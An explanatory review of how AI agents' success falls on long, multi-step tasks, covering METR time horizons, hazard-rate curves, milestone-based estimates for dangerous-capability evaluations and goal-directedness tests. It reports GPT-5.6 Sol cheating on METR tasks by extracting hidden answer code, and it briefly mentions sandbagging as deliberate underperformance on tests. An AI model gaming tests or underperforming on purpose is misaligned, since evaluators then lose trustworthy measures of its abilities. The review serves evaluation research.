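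None of this measures the gap for the strongest models, because the multi-application benchmarks don't test the parts of each task separately. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers and concluded that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on whole tasks. The review is somewhat weaker evidence than its size suggests, because most of the papers qualified for inclusion by analysing errors or questioning existing scores. Still, the examples from *OS-Omni* show that frontier models were making mistakes at the level of the whole task in late 2026, even on interfaces they could operate.

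### Training on single skills and on linked tasks

If agents fail to combine skills because they have seldom practised doing so, training should help, but practising the skills separately seems to do little. *Back to Basics* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on generated web exercises, most of which required a single basic operation and named it in the instruction. The model improved at each kind of operation it practised, including on websites it had not trained on, but its success rate on 62 tasks written by people rose only from 38.7% to 39.2%.

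The success rate on individual operations within those 62 tasks also barely improved, from 44.1% to 45.1%. The model had become better at an operation when an exercise named it, but that did not help when it had to infer from a broader request that the operation was needed. A success rate from the exercises would therefore be the wrong number to use in a product estimate for the real tasks.

Yang, Xu and colleagues trained a model on combined tasks instead. AI coding agents built 448 simulated services, such as e-mail, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools in total. For each training task, a program picked five services and took a random walk of 7 to 12 visits among them. Each step needed information that only the previous service could supply. The walk also returned to at least one service, which the model had to check again because a step in between had made its earlier reading out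 of date. A coding agent then turned the walk into a realistic request and had to solve the task itself before submitting it.

The services combine exactly as STRIPS assumes. Write sⱼ for the state of service *j* before an action and s′ⱼ for its state afterwards. When the agent acts in service *i*,

s′ⱼ = sⱼ for every other service *j*.

An action in one service never has hidden side effects in another, and information moves between services only when the agent transfers it. This set-up is useful for studying agents because any failure to combine working services must come from the agent. In real office software, by contrast, a change in a customer database may automatically send an e-mail.

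The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3,000 successful runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 further tasks. Qwen's success rate on AutomationBench rose from 10.3% to 32.3%, and its partial score rose from 41.9% to 72.7%.

The most informative result comes from comparing two versions of the model that learned only by imitation. One learned from 1,000 runs that each used a single service, and the other from 1,000 runs that each used linked services.

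| Training | AutomationBench | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| 1,000 single-service runs | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| 1,000 linked runs | 33.3% | 17.5% |

τ³-Banking is a test of customer support for a bank, in which the agent must look up information and follow the bank's policies. On both tests, practice with single services had little effect, while practice with linked ones helped a great deal. Familiarity with tools such as e-mail therefore can't explain most of the gain, because the single-service runs provided some of that too. He and colleagues' bound on failure in combined tasks offers an explanation, since practice with one service never covers the moment when an agent must take a value from one place and use it in another.

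The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of combination. A linked run involves five services instead of one and presumably more tool calls, so 1,000 linked runs contain more practice of every kind. The researchers mention greater complexity and diversity as possible reasons for the gain. A stricter test would give both versions the same number of tool calls and the same mix of services.

With that reservation, the result agrees with Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions. However, Yuan and colleagues' gains came from reinforcement learning, whereas most of Yang, Xu and colleagues' improvement came from imitation. Yang, Xu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, with extra reward for requirements that the model seldom met, so that it would finish more tasks. This added only 1.2 percentage points on average across eight benchmarks.

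The gain on AutomationBench also levelled off quickly. The model scored 33.3% after 1,000 linked runs, 32.7% after 3,000, and 32.3% after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose runs it had imitated, scored 36.3%. The training may therefore have taught the smaller model most of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash could already do, without making it better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash at combining services.

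## How success falls as tasks get longer

GPT-4o-mini succeeded 97% of the time on web tasks with three parts, but only 46% of the time on those with eight. Other researchers have measured this decline over a much wider range of task lengths, up to tasks that take a skilled person many hours, and have looked for a simple curve to describe it. If such a curve existed, we could predict an agent's success at any length from a single number, without a list of its skills.

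### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Experienced contractors attempt most of them, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

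METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite has few very long tasks and the best models now solve most of the shorter ones. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

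The trouble became plain in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
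| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. In the same month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon therefore describes an agent on one kind of task, and an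 agent's horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its horizon on other kinds.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = e^(−λt),

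where λ is the failure rate, or *hazard rate*. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

The formula also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

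This is the product estimate again, with human time in place of separately measured skills, because

e^(−λ(t₁ + t₂)) = e^(−λt₁) × e^(−λt₂).

The formula gives the same forecast whether a one-hour task is cut into six ten-minute steps or sixty one-minute steps. The chain rule makes each step's chance of success conditional on the earlier steps, but the formula assumes the steps are independent. It also makes a very strong uniformity assumption, that any two steps that take people equally long are equally risky for the agent. METR's tasks make both assumptions doubtful, because METR chooses tasks that cannot be split into independent pieces, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

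Even so, the formula fitted METR's data on 170 tasks about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. It predicts that the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord judged the difference to be within the noise. The formula fitted human results less well. People's success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

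### Rates that seem to decline

Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here *s* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's formula. If *k* is above 1, the rate rises as the task goes on. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

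This persuaded Ord. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, he withdrew the constant rate and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. The change matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far from it. For an agent, or a person, with a horizon of ten hours, the curves predict:

| Shape *k* | Success at 20 hours | Success at 40 hours | Task length for 99% success |
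|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 25% | 6% | 8.7 minutes |
| 0.6 (AI agents) | 35% | 20% | 31 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 41% | 31% | 0.4 seconds |

The last figure is not credible, because a professional who can complete ten-hour projects half the time can also be relied on for tasks that take longer than a fraction of a second. The data constrain the curve around 50%, but its value at 99% is extrapolated. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve, and each fits better for seven models. Ord notes, however, that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart would take more than 10,000 very easy tasks.

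### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A deeper problem with reading a falling rate off these curves is that each point comes from different tasks. Researchers compared one-hour tasks with two-hour tasks, but didn't measure an agent's chances in the second hour of a task after it had got through the first.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.0 per hour. The rate is constant within each task.

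| Tasks | Success at one hour | Success at two hours | Apparent success in the second hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Hard | 37% | 14% | 37% |
| All together | 64% | 48% | 75% |

In the pooled figures, 64% of attempts get through the first hour, and 75% of those get through the second. The second hour looks safer because most attempts on hard tasks fail in the first. Hard tasks account for half of the attempts at the start but only 29% of those still going after an hour. This is the same effect as with the bright and dim rooms.

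Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) analysed it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. In the class of models Zhao considers, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and enough variation between tasks would produce the same curve in all three cases. More data of the same kind would not show which case is true. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant failure rate, yet the fitted shape was 0.53.

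METR's tasks do vary this much. Of those that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate is largely the average of tasks it can do and tasks it can't. Knowing the length of a particular task therefore does little to help a planner decide whether to give it to GPT-5.

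### What repeated runs add

Running the same task twice helps distinguish a mix of easy and hard tasks from a failure rate that really falls, since both can produce the same single-run curve. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 82% for easy tasks and 14% for hard ones, or 48% on average. If all tasks were alike and the failure rate fell, each run of a one-hour task would have a 64% chance of success, and both runs would succeed only 40% of the time.

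The 48% is also the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks. That is no coincidence, since two runs of one hour expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of two hours if the rate is constant. Zhao's general formula is

P(both runs succeed at length *t*) = S(2^(1/k) × t),

where *S* is the curve for single runs and *k* is now the shape within tasks. So *k* follows from how far one has to shift the single-run curve to get the paired one.

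Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no evidence of falling rates in any of the main analyses. In the older of two data releases, the estimated rates rose within a task for all five leading models. In the newer release, the evidence for rising rates disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times METR had measured instead of estimated. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent.

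Even this result requires the further assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. That may not hold in programming, where the ten-hour task probably starts with more code to read. Success rates for whole tasks generally can't show such a difference, however many runs there are.

Zhao therefore tested it directly with chains of arithmetic. The model starts from a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the result and the next two entries. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B got all 24 of these steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 (72%) when it continued. With gpt-oss-20b and chains twice as long, the drop was about 32 percentage points.

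The product estimate is far too high here. With 87% success on each half, it predicts 76% for the whole chain, but Zhao's figures imply that Qwen3-8B got all 48 steps right in at most 22% of runs. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. This clearly violates independence from context, because the numbers and sums in the first half had not changed. When Zhao gave the model the correct 24th value and set the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to the level of the short chains.

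These results come from small models doing exercises, and it is uncertain how much they apply to long software projects. Even there, a tester who wants to know whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on has to record whether each run is still on track at a fixed checkpoint, and ideally should also set the same task at two lengths.

### Steady decline and sudden collapse

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) measures task length in steps instead of human time. It covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of task, such as keeping track of account balances or applying a series of edits to a string. If the success rate *r* is the same at every step, the product estimate for *H* steps is *r*^*H*, which is another way of expressing a constant failure rate. This geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model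 and task.

In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then collapsing. Mittal's fourth task shows that the collapse can come with little warning. The agent has to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each link to find the next.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
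| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

The geometric formula, applied to Qwen2.5-72B's success rate at eight steps, predicts 76% at sixteen. The measured rates look like multiples of 1/15, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but chance can hardly explain such a large gap between the predicted and measured rates. All nine models are old, and current ones would surely get further along the chain. We don't know whether they would also fail abruptly, and a test would have to go beyond eight steps to show it.

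Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising failure rate. The drop doesn't establish that, because once an account balance is wrong, later balances tend to be wrong too, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of making a *first* mistake never changed. Measuring that chance requires looking only at runs that are still correct.

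The study's forecasts for real benchmarks have a related flaw. They are 42% success at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, supposedly based on an average reliability of 61% per step, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The forecasts could start so high and fall so slowly because they average the curves of strong and weak models, which would be the same pooling effect.

When Mittal shortened the history that the models could see, their success fell faster as tasks got longer. This need not contradict Zhao's result, because Zhao lengthened the lists that the model had to search, while Mittal removed part of the model's record of its own work. An agent may do worse both when it has too much to search and when it loses part of that record.

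### Recovering from mistakes

Multiplying success rates assumes that every failure is final. This was nearly true in Mittal's tasks, where the first error typically came about a third of the way through a run and the models rarely recovered from it. In real work, agents can often recover from errors. For example, if a program doesn't compile, the agent can read the error message and try again.

An agent with a 5% chance of error at each step of a 20-step task succeeds 36% of the time if every error is fatal. If it notices and repairs four errors out of five, only 1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and it succeeds 82% of the time. An agent that can't locate its mistakes may still benefit from a reliable test of the finished work. If it makes three independent attempts, each with a 36% chance of success, the chance that at least one passes is 74%. But attempts at the same task are often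 not independent, and more attempts would not help on the third of tasks that GPT-5 always fails.

The good fit of the constant rate is weak evidence for Ord's inference that agents recover badly from mistakes. In the 20-step example, repairs slow the decline, but the agent's success still falls by a constant factor at each step, so the curve has the same shape whether or not the agent can recover. The lower value of *k* for people is similarly weak evidence for Hamilton's reading that they correct errors better, because a group of people with different abilities would also produce a lower value, even if none of them corrected any errors. Settling either question requires a record of what happens after each error.

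An agent's ability to recover also depends on the state its failure leaves the environment in, as with the SayCan robot that sometimes lifted the whole tower of blocks. Two agents that succeed equally often at each step may therefore perform very differently on long tasks if they make different mistakes.

### From never to always

Success on long tasks can also change quickly from one model to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports on its hardest network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical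 fault stopped its twelfth.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. Nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and all twelve came from a single network.

A smaller improvement in skill could produce a jump like this. If breaking in took 50 steps and every error were fatal, a model with 90% reliability per step would succeed about once in 200 attempts, and one with 99.9% would succeed 95% of the time. Alternatively, the older model may have been good enough at everything except one essential ability, such as finding a flaw that nobody had planted. The totals fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires records of how far each failed run got.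 Such records also make it possible to estimate success from separately tested milestones.

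## Estimating success on a whole task from its parts

An AI agent that fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task, such as setting up its own servers or acquiring money, may still be able to do it. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all ten 99% of the time, and a user could run it thousands of times. If an evaluator starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test, ten failures still leave a 2.5% chance that the true rate is above about 28%. Lowering that 28% to 1 in 2,700 would take nearly 10,000 failed attempts, each of which might last hours. Evaluators have therefore tried to estimate success on the whole task from shorter tests of its parts.

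### The milestone method

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method for tasks like these. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain how it works. Evaluators divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order. They start the agent at each milestone as if it had passed the earlier ones, using a state that a person has prepared, and run it several times from there. If Mᵢ stands for passing milestone *i*, the estimate for the whole task is

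P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability, except that it uses states the tester prepared, such as a standard grip on the key, instead of the states the agent would have reached by itself.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one of Phuong and colleagues' results, for "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues estimated the chance of completing the task in one attempt at below 1 in 2,700.

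With a uniform prior, the probability density of a milestone's success rate *p* after ten failures is 11(1 − *p*)¹⁰, which has a mean of 1/12, or 8.3%. Multiplying the four means gives

(1/12)⁴ = 1/20,736.

The upper bound is higher because the true rates may be above their means. The product of the four unknown rates has a 97.5% probability of being below this bound, which is about 1 in 2,725. Multiplying the four separate upper limits of 28% would give a much higher bound, about 1 in 150, but all four rates are very unlikely to be that high at once.

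This calculation treats the four rates as unrelated. If the agent failed at every milestone for the same reason, such as misusing the command line, one improvement could raise all four rates together. The estimate also falls as the number of milestones grows. Ten failures at each of eight milestones would give a mean estimate of 1 in 430 million, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that each milestone is a separate obstacle.

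When an agent succeeds some of the time, milestones make the estimate more precise. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one once in 20 attempts, so it completes the task once in 400. Out of 100 runs of the whole task, about 95 end at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. The standard error of the measured success rate is about 200% of the true value. Testing each milestone separately with 100 runs reduces it to about 65%.

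### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks that were easy enough for them to measure success directly. The agents, based on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, had to run programs and solve logic and mathematics problems. They submitted intermediate results, which showed whether they had passed each milestone. The researchers ran every task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. As starting points for the runs from a milestone, they used the agent's own successful runs up to that milestone instead of human-written solutions.

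They scored the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required every intermediate result to be correct and in the right order, while the other method checked only the final answer. The table shows six of the tasks and the average of all ten.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of estimate | Success, strict grading | Success, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
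| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Analysis of food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Freon quantities | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | | 46% | 58% |

Under strict grading, the estimates were close, and only the program task fell outside its interval. That miss may be chance, since the measured 1% is a single success in 100 runs, and an agent with a true rate of 0.1% would do that well about one time in ten. When only the final answer counted, the agents succeeded more often than the upper end of the estimate in seven of the ten tasks.

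The close match under strict grading is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. The later milestones started from the agent's own earlier successes, so the chain rule guarantees that the product of the milestone success rates approaches the strict success rate as the number of runs grows. The experiment therefore does little to test whether states prepared by people give the right rates.

### Shortcuts and clean starting states

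The estimates were too low because agents can reach the right answer without passing every milestone. In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 complete runs did so. An agent may do the steps in another order, guess an intermediate result, or complete a step without submitting it properly. In one problem about running pace, the graders expected an intermediate answer in kilometres per hour, but a model worked in marathons per hour.

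The milestone method estimates the chance that one plan works, while the success rate includes every plan the agent might use. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, so the method's error is probably larger for open-ended work. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the bugs in several orders.

Prepared states can cause the opposite error, an overestimate, when they are easier to work from than the states an agent reaches, as they were for the household robot. Similarly, in the program task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and the programs they produced were poor. Continuing from those programs gave the estimate of 0.1%, while continuing from a human-written solution gave 4.3%, higher than both measured success rates. A prepared state can also reveal part of the solution, since an agent that starts at the third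 milestone can see which approach worked for the first two.

The two errors may partly cancel out, but evaluators can't count on that for a new task. When they want to rule out a dangerous ability, underestimating success is more harmful than overestimating it.

Phuong and colleagues also had a fallback for milestones that the agent never passes. The agent proposes several next actions, ranked by how likely the language model is to produce them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If that is action number *i*, the estimate is multiplied by

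1 / (*i*(*i* + 1)).

Even a perfect first choice therefore halves the estimate. The doubling task has eight milestones, so eight first choices in a row give 1/256, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues report the same estimate for this task, although the agent completed it 96% of the time. The fallback underestimated success on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little relation to the measured rates.

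### What a clean record can guarantee

A bound on one attempt is of limited use if the agent can try again. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore ask what a *clean sheet*, a record with no successes at any milestone, implies about a long series of attempts.

The estimate starts with the success rates that are consistent with the test results. If an agent had an 8.8% chance of passing each of four milestones, it would fail all forty test runs 2.5% of the time, because 0.912⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025. Any four rates with a larger product would make forty failures less likely. Unless the agent was unusually unlucky, its chance of passing all four milestones in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

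This is lower than Phuong and colleagues' bound of 1 in 2,700, but the two mean different things. The lower figure comes from a procedure that wrongly clears an agent at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true success rates. The 1 in 2,700 bound is based on updating a uniform prior with the test results, and that prior gives high success rates a lot of weight.

The chance of completing the task over many attempts depends on what a failure erases. Let *B* be the number of attempts, counting each try at a single milestone as one. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. There are *B* − 3 places in the series where such a run could occur, so the chance of completing the task is at most

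(*B* − 3) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, any four successes are enough, however many failures come between them. At the highest rates compatible with the clean sheet, the two rules give very different results:

| After a failure, the agent | Chance of completing the task in 50 attempts | Attempts for which the chance stays below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Starts again from the beginning | At most 0.3% | 169, or 185 with a more exact calculation |
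| Keeps its progress | Up to 65% | 10 |

Many real tasks are closer to the second row. For example, an agent that has rented a server still has it after failing to install a program. Ten failures at each milestone are therefore only weak evidence that an agent will fail the whole task if it can keep trying for a day.

Much larger tests would be needed to rule out success over a long series of attempts. Showing that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts would require about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

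Some tasks save progress only at certain checkpoints. Suppose the agent has to pass three milestones in a row before its progress is saved, and then one more milestone. With enough attempts, it will almost certainly pass the last one, but the group of three may remain an obstacle. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in the limit of rare successes and many attempts, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the milestones in such difficult groups and assigns almost none to the rest.

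To use these results, an evaluator has to know what each failure changes, which is the kind of information that PCML's capability models record.

The guarantee also depends on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the *transport assumption*: the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than in the test, no matter what has happened before. The test runs do not check this assumption. Unusually clean prepared states do not violate it, because they make the tested rates too high and the upper bound more cautious. It fails if the agent learns from failed attempts, or if it works better with its own files than with files a person prepared. The model also rules out routes that skip a milestone, although Højmark and colleagues found that agents often take them.

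Keeping the *average* success rate within the limit is not enough. Suppose that 5% of the time an agent chooses an approach that works for every milestone, and otherwise it fails at all of them. If the agent chooses a new approach for each test, its measured success rate is 5% for every milestone, and the product for four milestones is 1 in 160,000. But the agent completes the whole task once in 20 attempts on average. The product is too low because, as with the bright and dim rooms, success at one step makes success at the next more likely. There is also a 13% chance that the agent would fail all of forty attempts.

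### Predicting how well a model builds towers

Estimates from parts can also be too high for language models, even when no physical handover can fail. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on text-based tasks with three to five blocks. It measured how well each model did the parts of a task, used the results to predict the model's score on the whole task, and compared the prediction with the actual score.

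In the simplest task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It is not given their heights, which lie between 5 and 10 cm, but it can measure each block any number of times. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so averaging several measurements gives a better estimate. If the blocks are 8.5 and 8 cm tall, one measurement of each identifies the taller one 67% of the time, and averaging nine measurements of each raises this to 90%.

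In a separate task, the researchers had a model estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, a program added randomly chosen errors from the record to the true heights and picked the two blocks that appeared tallest. The average height of these towers is the expected score if the model measures as accurately in the tower task as it did in the separate one. Unlike a product of success rates, this prediction accounts for small measurement errors that often don't lower the tower's height.

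Everitt and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as a model's tendency to use its abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score).

For example, if random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the prediction is 17 cm and the model achieves 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 75%.

Other tasks required dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the model was given the heights and only had to name the best division. In another, it also had to build the towers despite irrelevant text and random changes to its actions. The hardest version also required measuring the heights.

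No model clearly reached its predicted score on the two tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the gap could be chance. According to an online commentary, *GDM paper*, these two achieved more than 95% of the predicted gain over random choices, and GPT-4 achieved more than 70%. Several models reached their predicted scores when they only had to name the best division. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement.

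These shortfalls are modest compared with the household robot's, and the models are well behind current ones. According to the commentary, the test is mostly saturated, so it needs harder tasks to distinguish between stronger models.

### Too little effort or a failure to combine skills

Everitt and colleagues attribute the shortfall to weak goal-directedness, meaning that the models did not fully use the abilities they had. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure several times, but then built a poor pair of towers.

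Fewer measurements do not always mean less effort. In another run, the same model measured all four blocks once, found that two were probably the tallest, and measured only those two again. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and built the best possible tower. The difference between the predicted and actual scores is therefore better evidence than the number of measurements.

Changes to the prompt give the effort explanation some support. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and lower when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but the encouragement closed only part of the gap. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, that order matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, a task that hardly requires combining skills.

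Alternatively, the models' skills may not combine reliably. When asked to build a tall tower, rather than to estimate a height, the model has to work out for itself that it needs accurate heights. If it measures carefully only when asked for a measurement, its measuring skill is not independent of context. The web model that improved only at operations named in its instructions had a similar problem.

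Everitt and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether text length was the cause. They asked the Gemini models to estimate the height of each block in turn and then to build the towers, all in one conversation. The models generally did better than when they received the whole task at once, even though the conversation was at least as long. Text length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The experiment does not distinguish between the other two explanations, because asking for one step at a time both leaves the model less to plan and tells it which skill to use.

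A better test would change the amount of work without changing the skills involved. For example, researchers could ask a model in a single request to estimate the heights of one, five or twenty blocks, with nothing to build. If it estimates each height less carefully as the list grows, effort is the likely problem. If it stays careful until the request also involves building a tower, the problem is more likely to be combining the skills.

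A second test would compare two additions to the tower task. One would encourage the model without giving it information, and the other would state neutrally that the task requires heights accurate to 0.2 cm. If the encouragement helps more, that supports the effort explanation. If the neutral statement helps more, the model probably had not recognised that the larger task called for careful measurement.

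The two explanations also have different consequences for forecasting what an agent can do. If the model is only making too little effort, the prediction from the task's parts reflects its abilities better than its actual score, and a stronger prompt or some further training might close the gap. The commentary adds that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. If the model cannot combine the skills, its actual score is the better guide, at least until someone trains it on combinations.
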